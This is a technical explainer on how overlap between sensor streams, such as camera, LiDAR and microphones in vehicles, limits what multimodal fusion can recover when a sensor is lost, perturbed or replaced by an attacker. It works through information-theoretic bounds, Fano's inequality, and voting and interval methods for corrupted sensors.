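# How overlap between sensors limits the robustness of multimodal fusion

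## What sensors share and what only one of them sees

Multimodal fusion combines several kinds of input into one prediction. A self-driving car combines camera images with laser and radar measurements, and a video classifier combines pictures with sound. Each input channel is a stream, usually called a "modality" in the research literature. Engineers fuse streams so that one sensor can fill in what another misses, and so that it can stand in for another that breaks. How well one sensor can stand in for another, particularly when someone deliberately tampers with a sensor, depends on how much evidence the streams share.

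In a car with a camera and a LiDAR, the camera records colour and texture, so it can pick up signs, lane markings and traffic lights, but it does badly in glare and at night. The LiDAR measures distances with laser beams and produces a three-dimensional point cloud. It works in the dark but doesn't register colour. Both sensors therefore pick up a stopped lorry, but only the camera picks up the colour of a traffic light. Fog can degrade both at once, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion for vehicles, rates both as poor in those conditions.

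### Where the streams meet

A designer has to choose when to merge the two streams. Wei and colleagues write each option as an ordering of the same three operations. Encoding turns data into features, lists of numbers that summarise it. Merging combines the streams, and decoding turns features into an answer.

- Early fusion: decode(encode(merge(camera, LiDAR)))
- Middle fusion: decode(merge(encode(camera), encode(LiDAR)))
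- Late fusion: merge(decode(encode(camera)), decode(encode(LiDAR)))

In early fusion, the car might project its LiDAR points onto the camera image, so that some pixels carry a distance as well as a colour. This keeps all the detail, but a small error in aligning the two sensors attaches distances to the wrong pixels. Middle fusion merges features, often on a shared grid that represents the road from above. It tolerates misalignment better, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). *TriLICT* (2026), which presents a middle-fusion model for camera and LiDAR, describes the approach as dominant. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges the two finished lists of objects. This takes little computation and is modular, but if a detector has already discarded a faint pedestrian, the merging step can do little to recover it.

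The boundaries between types of fusion are loose in practice. PointPainting adds object categories predicted from the camera image to the LiDAR points before the main network runs. Wei and colleagues classify it as early fusion, with a footnote, while *TriLICT* lists it as feature-level (middle) fusion.

### Four ways for a stream to fail

Random noise is the mildest. Rain scatters some of the laser light, a dim scene makes the image grainy, and the errors follow statistics that an engineer can measure in advance. The textbook treatment, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out at length, is to treat every reading as probabilistic evidence about the true state of the world. If x is that state and z1 and z2 are the two readings, then

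p(x | z1, z2) ∝ p(x) · p(z1 | x) · p(z2 | x).

A noisy sensor has a broad likelihood p(z | x), so its reading changes the fused estimate only a little. Multiplying the sensors' likelihoods is correct if their errors are independent given x, but fog can easily make those errors dependent.

A stream is lost when it is absent or carries no information, for example because a cable has come loose or the lens has iced over. Usually the system can identify which stream is lost and fall back on whatever can be inferred from the other one.

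The remaining two failures require an attacker. In a bounded perturbation, the attacker can alter the stream only within a limit, such as changing each pixel by no more than a few shades. A person could usually still recognize what the altered image shows even when the model gets it wrong, so most of the evidence is still there and the fault lies in how the model uses it. In an arbitrary replacement, the attacker can change the stream without limit, for example by substituting a recording of an empty road for the live camera feed, so the original signal may be lost entirely.

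Both kinds of attack produce a corrupted stream, meaning one whose content is wrong and which the system has been given no reason to distrust. Replacing a stream is therefore worse than losing it, even though the evidence destroyed may be the same. Gammelli and colleagues describe validation gates, which give robots some protection against wild readings by discarding any measurement too far from what the current estimate predicts. Gates suit stray outliers, but an attacker who knows roughly where the threshold lies can keep each false reading just inside it.

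### Counting evidence in bits

To say how much two streams overlap, one needs a unit of evidence, and information theory supplies one. Let Y be the answer the system wants. The entropy of Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone has looked at a sensor:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent fair coins have 2, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0.

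Seeing a stream X usually removes some of that uncertainty. Write H(Y|X) for what remains, averaged over the values that X can take. The mutual information between answer and stream is then the reduction, which Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, write in the standard form:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

A fusion network computes a function of its input streams, so its output cannot contain more information about the answer than those streams contain together, however much processing it applies.

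Conditional mutual information measures what one stream adds for a system that already has the other. With X1 for the camera and X2 for the LiDAR,

I(Y;X1|X2) = H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2).

By the chain rule, I(Y;X1,X2) = I(Y;X2) + I(Y;X1|X2). Together, the two streams supply the information the LiDAR (X2) supplies alone, plus whatever the camera (X1) adds to it. Losing the camera therefore reduces the available information by exactly I(Y;X1|X2).

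Mutual information measures only how much a stream tells us about the answer. Two streams can each supply one bit about the answer without supplying the same bit, as *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) notes in a footnote. So even if the camera and the LiDAR are equally informative, one may not be able to replace the other.

### Splitting the evidence between two streams

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the cases. Their partial information decomposition divides everything that two streams reveal about an answer into four parts, none of them negative:

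- R, redundant information, which either stream supplies alone
- U1, unique information, which only the first stream supplies
- U2, the same for the second stream
- S, synergistic information, which appears only when a system reads both streams together

The parts have to add up to the ordinary quantities:

R + U1 = I(Y;X1)

R + U2 = I(Y;X2)

R + U1 + U2 + S = I(Y;X1,X2)

Subtract the second line from the third, apply the chain rule, and the result is

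U1 + S = I(Y;X1|X2).

This sum is the complementary information of the first stream, meaning what it contributes once the other is known. Some authors use "complementary" for S alone. The reasons Gammelli and colleagues give for fusing sensors match the parts fairly well. Several sensors may observe the same quantity, they may observe different aspects of the scene, or two weak cues may make a strong one. Their example of the last is a single camera paired with a motion sensor, which together recover the true scale of a scene.

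In the car example, suppose the answer Y consists of two independent fair bits, "obstacle ahead" and "light is red". The camera registers both without error, and the LiDAR registers only the obstacle, so H(Y) = 2, I(Y;X1) = 2 and I(Y;X2) = 1. The LiDAR adds no information about Y beyond what the camera provides, so I(Y;X2|X1) = U2 + S = 0. Since neither U2 nor S can be negative, both are zero. Subtraction then gives R = 1 for the obstacle bit, which the sensors share, and U1 = 1 for the light bit, which only the camera registers.

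The car loses no information if the LiDAR fails, but loses one bit if the camera fails. Without the camera, the LiDAR data still show whether there is an obstacle, but any guess about the colour of the light has only a 50% chance of being right. A better network cannot improve those odds, because the LiDAR data contain no information about the light.

Synergy behaves differently. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Either bit alone leaves the odds on Y even, so each has zero mutual information with Y, and R, U1 and U2 must all be zero. Together the two bits determine Y completely, so the one bit of information they carry about it is all S. Losing either stream destroys all the evidence, and an attacker who flips just one bit always flips the answer. Plain late fusion fails on this problem even with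 both sensors intact, because each detector can only output "fifty-fifty", whatever it receives, and combining two constants gives no information about Y.

Pure exclusive-or is a toy example, but some real tasks resemble it. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multi-Modal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of answering questions about pictures. The question "What is the color of the car?" fits a great many images, and the question and the image become strongly related only once the answer is known.

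The table sets these cases beside some others, with all values in bits.

| Answer Y | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | R | U1 | U2 | S | Lost with stream 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and light | both bits | obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One bit | the bit | the same bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent bits | first bit | second bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | first bit | second bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
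| 1 only if both bits are 1 | first bit | second bit | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### A dispute about the parts, and a sum that escapes it

The decomposition has four unknowns but only three independent equations, so one part needs its own definition before the others can be calculated. Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the streams give about each possible answer, averaged over all answers.

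The third row of the table shows a problem with this measure. Each stream in that row holds one bit that the other lacks, and the two share nothing. But each gives exactly one bit about every possible answer, and because the measure compares only the amount of information and not its content, it returns a full bit of redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposed another.

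Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started from decisions instead. They considered an agent who must choose an action and whose reward depends on Y. The first stream has unique information if, in at least one such problem, an agent who observes X1 can expect a higher reward than an agent who observes X2. To measure this, they consider every joint distribution that preserves the relation between Y and X1 and the relation between Y and X2, but lets the relation between the streams vary. U1 is the smallest value of I(Y;X1|X2) over these distributions. The table follows their definition, as do Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, who applied the framework to machine-learning datasets, where the parts are hard to estimate. However, *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) reported that there was still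 no general agreement on how to define the parts.

The disagreement between definitions has a limited effect on conclusions about robustness. In the third row, Williams and Beer's measure assigns the first stream zero bits of unique information and one bit of synergy, while the later definition assigns it one unique bit and no synergy. The sum is one bit either way, because U1 + S equals I(Y;X1|X2), which can be computed without a decomposition. In the obstacle-and-light example, the equations fix every term, so the choice of definition doesn't matter. Claims about R alone deserve more suspicion. Measuring overlap as I(Y;X1) − I(Y;X1|X2) gives R − S rather than R, and the result is zero in a case from Williams and Beer where R and S are each half a bit.

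### Two intuitions

The obstacle bit suggests that shared evidence protects a system, because good streams can outvote a bad one. But when only one stream carries the evidence, as with the light bit, the system seems to lose it if that stream fails.

Experiments on neural networks, with neurons in place of sensors, give some support to both. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, either to copy one input bit or to compute an exclusive-or. In some training runs they switched neurons off at random, a technique called dropout, which increased redundancy among the neurons in the trained networks. They then permanently removed neurons, starting with the most synergistic. The copying networks trained with dropout kept working until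 more than half of their neurons were gone, but the exclusive-or networks degraded quickly even when trained with dropout.

Those neurons fell silent rather than sending false signals, so they are lost streams. The difference matters in a car with one camera and one LiDAR. If the camera indicates a clear road and the LiDAR indicates an obstacle, there is no majority, and the disagreement alone does not reveal which sensor is wrong. If an attacker changes only the colour of the light, the sensors do not disagree, because LiDAR does not measure colour.

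## The least that losing a stream must cost

Suppose the car's camera fails without any tampering, the system detects the failure, and the LiDAR still works normally. The car's predictions may still get worse, and even a system that makes the best possible use of the LiDAR data cannot keep the decline below a certain minimum. That minimum depends only on how the two streams and the correct answer vary together, not on the network's architecture, its training, or where it merges the streams.

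### The ceiling under log loss

The minimum is easiest to calculate under a scoring rule called log loss. The system gives a probability to every possible answer, and when the true answer y becomes known it pays

loss = log₂(1 / q(y)),

where q(y) is the probability it had given to y. Full confidence in the right answer costs nothing, 50% costs 1 bit, and 25% costs 2 bits.

If the true probabilities given the sensor readings are p, a system that reports q has an average log loss of H(p) + D(p‖q). The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so reporting p minimizes the average loss, leaving only the entropy H(p). This holds beyond log loss. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) defines an entropy for every loss function as the smallest expected loss available at a given state of uncertainty, which for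 log loss is the ordinary entropy.

The cost of losing stream 1 then takes two lines:

least loss with both streams = H(Y|X1,X2), and with stream 2 alone = H(Y|X2)

increase = H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2) = I(Y;X1|X2)

Losing a stream raises the lowest achievable expected log loss by exactly that stream's complementary information. The information ceiling is the best performance any rule could reach from the remaining streams, and the rule that reports the true probabilities given those streams reaches it.

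In the obstacle-and-light example, losing the camera raises the least loss from zero to 1 bit and lowers accuracy on the pair from 100% to 50%. Losing the LiDAR changes neither figure. When the answer is 1 only if both input bits are 1, losing either stream raises the least loss to half a bit on average and lowers accuracy to 75%. Half the time the surviving bit is 0, which settles the answer, and half the time it is 1, which leaves 0 and 1 equally likely.

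Benchmark designers can use the same reasoning to work out what score to expect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) includes a synthetic test in which only the first stream shows the texture a model has to identify, and gives 10% as the highest accuracy achievable from the second stream alone.

### From bits to mistakes

Engineers more often count mistakes than bits. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?*, bracket the smallest possible error rate between two functions of the information. Write K for the number of possible answers, ε for the smallest error rate with both streams, and ε′ for the smallest error rate without stream 1. In bits, their Theorem 3.2 is

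(H(Y|X1,X2) − 1) / log₂K ≤ ε ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Y|X1,X2))

(H(Y|X1,X2) + I(Y;X1|X2) − 1) / log₂K ≤ ε′ ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Y|X1,X2) − I(Y;X1|X2))

Every rule makes at least as many mistakes as the left-hand side of each line, which is a form of Fano's inequality, and some rule makes no more than the right-hand side. The second line replaces H(Y|X1,X2) in the first with H(Y|X2), which equals H(Y|X1,X2) plus the complementary information.

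To prove the upper bound, suppose the most probable answer given a set of readings has probability m. The best guess is that answer, so it is right with probability m. No answer is more probable, so the entropy given those readings is at least log₂(1/m). Over all readings, m averages to 1 − ε. Since log₂(1/m) is convex in m, averaging gives H ≥ log₂(1/(1 − ε)), which is equivalent to ε ≤ 1 − 2^(−H).

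The two lines together can prove that losing a stream must do damage, but only if the lower bound without the stream exceeds the upper bound with it. When the two streams together determine the answer, this requires more than 1 bit of complementary information. The camera in the running example supplies exactly 1 bit, so the theorem cannot prove any damage there, even though losing the camera halves accuracy.

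At the other extreme, Li and colleagues argue that losing a stream with no complementary information does no harm, because the error rates with and without it then have the same bounds. This is not quite a proof, since two different numbers can share the same bounds, but the conclusion is right. If I(Y;X1|X2) is zero, the probabilities of the answers given both streams are the same as those given stream 2 alone, so losing stream 1 never changes the best decision.

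The lower bound has a worse problem with yes-or-no questions. With K = 2 the denominator is 1 and the entropy is at most 1, so the bound is never above zero. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, point out that this form is meaningless for two classes and recommend the stronger one:

h(ε′) + ε′ log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(Y|X2),

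where h(ε′) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε′. The proof, which *Quantum information theory* sets out in a box, imagines an extra signal that reveals whether the guess was right. That signal is worth at most h(ε′) bits. If the guess was right, nothing remains to find out. If it was wrong, which happens with probability ε′, at most K − 1 answers remain, and identifying the true one takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. These amounts have to cover all the uncertainty that was there. The weak form comes from rounding h(ε′) up to 1 and K − 1 up to K. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes the strong form as an exact maximum, so nobody can sharpen it knowing only the entropy and the number of answers.

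*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists several upper bounds, including one that limits the smallest error rate to at most half the remaining entropy in bits. This bound is tighter than the exponential one whenever less than 1 bit remains. The table compares the bounds with the true minimum in four cases, using the lower of these two upper bounds in each.

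| After the loss | K | Bits left | Weak Fano | Strong Fano | True least error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and light, no camera | 4 | 1 | 0% | 19% | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or, one bit left | 2 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 only if both bits are 1, one bit left | 2 | 0.5 | below 0% | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| 16 equally likely answers, narrowed to 8 | 16 | 3 | 50% | 51% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

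In every row the true figure equals the upper bound, because the remaining uncertainty is split evenly among a few answers. Fano's bound is exact when one answer is most likely and all the others share the remaining probability equally. A real task can fall anywhere between these two cases, so the number of bits alone does not determine the number of mistakes.

These limits apply to the best possible rule, and trained networks often do worse. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do More Modalities Always Help?* that a text-only model beat a text-and-image model that had lost its images in 26 of 27 settings. Li and colleagues conclude that designers should extract as much as possible from the surviving stream, which they describe as reducing complementary information. That can be true of a network's internal features, which may omit evidence the raw stream contains, but no encoder can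 change I(Y;X1|X2) for the raw streams.

### Information that changes no decision

A stream can carry complementary information and still make no difference to accuracy. Suppose the LiDAR data alone give a 90% probability that the road is clear. A working camera raises that to 95% two thirds of the time and lowers it to 80% the rest of the time, which averages to 90%. "Clear" is the more likely answer in every case, so choosing the more likely answer is equally accurate with or without the camera.

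The uncertainty with the LiDAR alone is h(0.9) = 0.469 bits. With the camera it is two thirds of h(0.95) plus one third of h(0.8), or 0.432 bits, so the camera adds about 0.037 bits of information. But "clear" is the best guess whether its probability is 95%, 90% or 80%, so the car gives the same answer with or without the camera and is right 90% of the time.

A lemma in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) explains the difference. For any loss function, the benefit of extra evidence is the average of some convex function V at the updated probabilities, minus V at the original ones. For log loss, V is curved everywhere, so any shift in probability brings a gain on average. For accuracy on a two-way question, V is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of one of the answers. Its graph is two straight lines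 that meet at 50%, and shifts that stay on one line produce no gain on average. The camera therefore improves accuracy only if it sometimes moves the probability across 50%.

The 0.037 bits can still be valuable. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs 15 units and hitting an obstacle costs 100. Without the camera, the chance of an obstacle is 10% and the car should drive on, at an expected cost of 10. With the camera, it drives on when the chance is 5%, at an expected cost of 5, and stops when the chance is 20%, at an expected cost of 12, since four in five of those stops are unnecessary. The average cost is then about 7.3. Losing the camera would raise it by about 2.7, which a table of accuracies would not show.

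Jiao and colleagues also give a reason to measure a stream's worth by information rather than accuracy. For example, the surviving sensor might leave a 15% chance of a car ahead, 15% of a van and 70% of an empty road. Half the time, a working second sensor establishes that the road is empty. The other half, it leaves 30% for a car, 30% for a van and 40% for an empty road. "Empty" is always the best guess, so accuracy stays at 70% and the second sensor looks useless. But if "car" and "van" are merged into "vehicle", then "vehicle" becomes the best guess in the doubtful half of cases, at 60%, and the second sensor raises accuracy from 70% to 80%.

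This sensor never helped tell cars from vans, so merging those two labels should not have made it more valuable. Jiao and colleagues state this principle as an axiom and prove that, with three or more possible answers, only mutual information satisfies it, up to a constant factor. When another stream is already available, the corresponding measure is conditional mutual information, which here is about 0.396 bits with either set of labels. With only two possible answers, the axiom is much weaker, and accuracy also satisfies it.

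### Numerical answers

Some systems estimate a number, such as the distance to the car in front. When that number Y lies between −1 and 1, Li and colleagues claim that losing stream 1 raises the smallest possible mean squared error by at most ½ I(Y;X1|X2). This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that losing the stream must raise the error at all.

Losing a stream that carries information about the target does not always increase the squared error. Suppose Y is the sideways position of another vehicle, equally likely to be −1 (left), 0 (centre) or 1 (right), and the lost stream shows how far the vehicle is from the centre but not on which side. The stream carries 0.918 bits of information about Y, but the estimate that minimises squared error is 0 with or without it, so the error does not change.

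The constant ½ is also too small. If Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and only the lost stream reveals which, losing that stream raises the smallest possible squared error from 0 to 1, while half the complementary information is half a bit, or 0.35 nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

*The final form of Tao's inequality* contains a proof by Ahlswede that provides the steps needed to correct the bound. The increase in squared error is the average squared gap between the estimate from stream 2 alone and the estimate from both streams. Because Y lies between −1 and 1, that gap is no larger than the total absolute difference between the probabilities of Y given stream 2 alone and those given both. Pinsker's inequality limits this difference to the square root of twice the divergence between the two distributions, in nats. Squaring and averaging gives an increase of at most 2 I(Y;X1|X2). In the example,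 the corrected limit is 1.39, above the true increase of 1. The constant ½ would be correct if Y lay between 0 and 1, a range half as wide.

### When an attacker replaces the stream

So far the camera has merely failed. The ceiling applies equally when someone replaces its feed at will. Let f be any rule for combining the two streams, and let the attacker discard the real camera feed and play footage picked at random from an archive, with no regard to the scene in front of the car. Call the footage X1′. It is independent of both the answer and the LiDAR reading. The prediction f(X1′, X2) therefore depends on the LiDAR reading and on some irrelevant randomness, and anyone could compute it with a LiDAR and a pile of old tapes. No rule of that kind has an average loss below H(Y|X2). So

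loss under the worst replacement ≥ loss under random footage ≥ H(Y|X2),

and the loss exceeds the best clean loss by at least I(Y;X1|X2).

This attacker does not need to know the model, the LiDAR reading or the right answer. The argument is a case of the data-processing inequality, which van Rooyen states for experiments in general. Adding noise to an observation cannot make it more useful under any loss function, so the argument does not depend on log loss. An attacker who can choose which stream to replace will pick the more damaging one, so the log loss is at least the larger of H(Y|X1) and H(Y|X2). For the obstacle-and-light car, this bound is 1 bit, and no network can guarantee more than 50% accuracy.

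Li and colleagues study a setting close to this one. They assume that a broken sensor keeps sending input that carries no information, and that the model has no indication that the sensor is broken. In their experiments they set the missing data to zero, which an attacker who replaces a stream could also do. A cleverer attacker can do more than the minimum harm, because footage chosen to mislead is worse than random footage, and a system that cannot identify the bad stream may not reach the ceiling.

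The proof assumes that the attacker can erase the connection between the stream and the answer, which an attacker limited to a bounded perturbation may not be able to do. Suppose the camera reports the traffic light as a single number, 1 for red and −1 for green, and the attacker may shift it by at most 0.3. Red readings lie between 0.7 and 1.3 and green ones between −1.3 and −0.7, so a rule that looks only at the sign is always right, even though losing the camera would remove a full bit of information. If the attacker may shift the number by 1, they can make it 0 for both colours, and the ceiling applies again.

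Between those extremes some evidence may survive. For an attacker who sees only the stream they alter, the unavoidable cost of turning X1 into X1′ is

I(Y;X1|X2) − I(Y;X1′|X2),

the complementary information before the attack minus what remains after it. When someone changes each pixel of a photograph by only a few shades, this cost is usually close to zero, so the ceiling does not stop a better network from reading the photograph correctly.

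### The drop and the floor

The drop in performance from losing a stream is easy to confuse with the floor, which is the best performance still available after the loss. When X1 is lost, I(Y;X1|X2) measures the drop. The floor depends on I(Y;X2), the information that X2 supplies about Y on its own.

Two cars both have to report the obstacle and the colour of the light. One has two LiDARs, each of which detects only the obstacle. The other has one LiDAR and one detector that registers only the light's colour. The two-LiDAR car reports both correctly 50% of the time, and its accuracy stays at 50% if either LiDAR fails, so its drop is zero. The mixed car reports both correctly 100% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 50% if either sensor fails. Although its drop is 50 points, the mixed car is never less accurate than the two-LiDAR car and is usually much more accurate.

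The overlap between the two LiDARs removed the drop by making the second sensor redundant, which lowered the clean performance and left the floor unchanged. More generally, under log loss, changing the overlap between streams cannot change the floor if each stream's own information about the answer stays the same. To raise the floor, a designer has to make the surviving stream more informative by itself, for example by fitting a second camera that also sees the light. That usually creates overlap too, and this overlap does protect the car against a camera failure.

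This may help explain a finding that Wen and colleagues report in their survey. In experiments with a measure called InfoMeter, lower mutual information between camera and LiDAR was associated with higher accuracy in 3D object detection. Sensors that overlap less can provide more information together when both work. The finding doesn't show how well either sensor would perform alone, and mutual information between two sensors also includes shared detail that is irrelevant to the task.

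The same distinction applies to adding a third stream, X3, when the system always knows which streams it has lost. If one of the old streams fails, the system can ignore X3 and do exactly as well as it would have without it. If X3 fails, the system still has its two original streams. Adding X3 therefore never lowers the performance floor. Under log loss, this follows from H(Y|X2,X3) ≤ H(Y|X2).

Adding a sensor can, however, increase the drop in accuracy when a sensor fails. If the two-LiDAR car is given a camera that registers both bits, its clean accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. If the camera then fails, accuracy returns to 50%, the same as before the camera was added. Judged by the drop alone, the camera would seem to have made the car more fragile. A new sensor can also make an old one matter more. If the answer is the exclusive-or of X1 and X3, X1 is useless without X3, so losing X1 removes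 no information about the answer before X3 is added, but removes a full bit afterwards.

### Hearing a vehicle the camera cannot see

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, apply the ceiling to a real road problem. At a blind junction, a building hides an approaching vehicle from every sensor that needs a line of sight, but the sound of its engine and tyres bends around the corner. They use recordings from an array of 56 microphones to infer a hidden state z: whether a vehicle is coming, from which direction and how fast. Their split of the information is

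I(z; sound and vision) = I(z; sound) + I(z; vision | sound).

They call the first term recoverable, since it remains available when vision fails, and the second vision-unique and irrecoverable. This split again follows from the chain rule. The second term would also include synergy, so it matches complementary information rather than unique information in the narrow sense.

The lower bound on the error rate for presence and rough direction uses the weak form of Fano's inequality, so it is loose here. If the question is only whether a vehicle is coming, there are two possible answers and the bound is never above zero. With three equally likely answers (no vehicle, left or right), a system with no information about the vehicle would be wrong 67% of the time, but the bound is only 37%.

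For exact direction and speed they use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the readings changes as the true value changes. Its reciprocal is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of a single quantity can have. If J_s and J_v are the Fisher information in sound and in vision, the limits are

variance ≥ 1 / (J_s + J_v) with both streams, and variance ≥ 1 / J_s with sound alone.

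As a hypothetical example, suppose the microphones alone could locate a vehicle to within 3° and the camera alone to within 1°. Then J_s is 1/9 and J_v is 1, in units of one over degrees squared. Together the sensors could locate the vehicle to within about 0.95°, and losing the camera would raise that limit to 3°.

The limits differ for bearing, presence and speed. As a source moves towards the line of the array, the information about its bearing shrinks to zero, but the information about its presence and speed does not. The recordings show something similar. The median bearing error was 3.4° once a vehicle was in view. While the vehicle was hidden, the estimate locked onto reflections from the surroundings, and whether it pointed left or right depended on the junction, not on the vehicle's true side.

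Presence was easier to recover. The test set had 42 hidden approaches and 41 recordings without a hazard, all from a stationary car. At the chosen setting, the system detected 88% of the approaches, on average 1.7 seconds before the vehicle came into view. It also raised an estimated 107 false alarms an hour (95% interval 19 to 214), based on about six minutes of hazard-free sound. The detection rate shows that sound carries a good deal of evidence about presence, but Xu and Sankar do not estimate I(z; sound), so it is unknown how far the system falls below the ceiling. On recordings from a moving car, whose own noise drowns out much of the signal, the system detected only 29% of approaches at the same setting.

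Their method also exploits evidence that the simple ceiling leaves out, because the proof above assumes that the failure of a stream reveals nothing about the answer. At a blind junction, hearing a vehicle and seeing none is evidence that the vehicle is hidden. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the camera misses a vehicle in plain view, which Xu and Sankar measured at between 4% in good conditions and 97% under the heaviest image noise they added. If the sound made a hidden vehicle and a visible one equally likely, an empty picture would raise the probability that the vehicle is hidden from 50% to 96% at the lower miss rate, but only to 51% at the higher one.

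Adding J_s and J_v is valid only if the errors in sound and vision are independent given the true state, which Xu and Sankar assume. They note that this holds only approximately when one cause disturbs both sensors, as heavy rain does when it dirties the lens and raises the background noise. Two equally precise sensors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 supply only a third more Fisher information than one of them, whereas independent errors would double it. The sum then overstates what the car could do with both streams working, and so overstates the drop from losing one. The correlation does not affect the limit for sound alone, 1 / J_s, but the rain raises that limit because background noise lowers J_s just when the car has to rely on sound.

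## Why outvoting a corrupted stream needs more overlap than replacing a lost one

Suppose two sensors each report, without error, whether the road ahead is blocked or clear, and both are equally likely. The sensors overlap completely, so if either one fails, the system can still tell whether the road is blocked, as long as it knows which sensor failed.

An attacker who flips one of the two bits does far more damage. The readings now disagree, which reveals the attack but not its location, because two different worlds produce the same readings:

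| | Truth | Attacker alters | Sensor 1 reads | Sensor 2 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | blocked | sensor 2 | blocked | clear |
| World B | clear | sensor 1 | blocked | clear |

A rule receives only the readings, so it must behave identically in both worlds. If it answers "blocked" with probability p, it is right with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B, and those cannot both exceed 50%. An attacker can make every rule do no better than chance by choosing at random which sensor to flip. The readings then always disagree, and either pattern of disagreement is equally likely whether the road is blocked or clear. Neither knowing the attacker's method nor having more training data helps.

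Under log loss, the lowest expected loss rises from 0 to 1 bit, the same as with no sensors. The earlier lower bound for a replaced stream, H(Y|X2), is zero here. The bound still holds, but the loss can be much higher when the system cannot identify the corrupted stream.

### How many copies it takes

A third copy breaks the tie, because if the attacker alters one of the three, the other two agree and outvote it. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2021 paper, analyzes a vehicle that votes among three speed sensors and stays safe if the attacker controls at most one.

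The same reasoning works for any number k of bad copies:

- Surviving k known losses takes k + 1 copies, so that one is left.
- Detecting k corruptions also takes k + 1. At least one copy is intact, so if all of them agree, they agree on the truth. With only k copies, the attacker could change them all alike.
- Correcting k corruptions takes 2k + 1, so that the intact copies outnumber the altered ones. With 2k copies the vote can split evenly, and the two worlds return.

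| Copies | Known losses survived | Corruptions detected | Corruptions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

A system that knows which e streams it has lost can ignore them, but it still needs 2k + 1 remaining streams to outvote k corrupted ones among them, for a total of 2k + e + 1. One corrupted stream that the system can't identify therefore uses up as much redundancy as two known losses.

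The same arithmetic applies to error-correcting codes. The Hamming distance between two messages is the number of places where they differ. Three copies of a bit read either 000 or 111, which are a distance of 3 apart. If every pair of valid messages differs in at least d places, a receiver can fill in up to d − 1 known gaps, detect up to d − 1 errors, and correct any number of errors below d/2.

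*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) applies this to sensors by treating each sensor's whole record over time as one symbol of a message. In one example, a system has five sensors, and an attacker controls two of them. Two of the system's possible states would produce the same record at sensor 1 but different records at the other four. Sensors 2 and 3 show the records that the first state would produce, and sensors 4 and 5 show those of the second. Either the first state is true and the attacker altered sensors 4 and 5, or the second is true and the attacker altered sensors 2 and 3. Three of the five sensors are intact in both cases, but sensor 1 can't be used to tell the cases apart because its record would be the same in each.

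### When readings are ranges

Sensors measure distance or speed to within some tolerance, so intact ones rarely agree exactly. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, dealt with this by having each sensor report an interval, which contains the true value if the sensor is intact. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value, so a point in fewer than n − f intervals cannot be the true value. The fused interval runs from the smallest to the largest point that is in at least n − f intervals.

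Suppose four sensors measure the same distance and at most one is faulty. A reads 20–24 m, B 22–28 m, C 23–27 m and D 29–32 m. Three intervals overlap only between 23 and 24 m, so that is the fused interval, and D must be faulty because its interval lies outside that range.

If D reads 26–29 m instead, B, C and D also overlap, between 26 and 27 m. A and D cannot both be right, but nothing shows which is wrong. The fused interval has to cover both possibilities, so it widens from 1 m to 4 m.

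Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo’s Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer to check the proof that the fused interval always contains the truth. He discusses the same ambiguity and warns that the sudden widening could jolt the vehicle's controls. He generally prefers a method by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. In the example, this method gives 23–27 m for both readings of D, which avoids the jump, but its interval is wider than Marzullo's in the first case.

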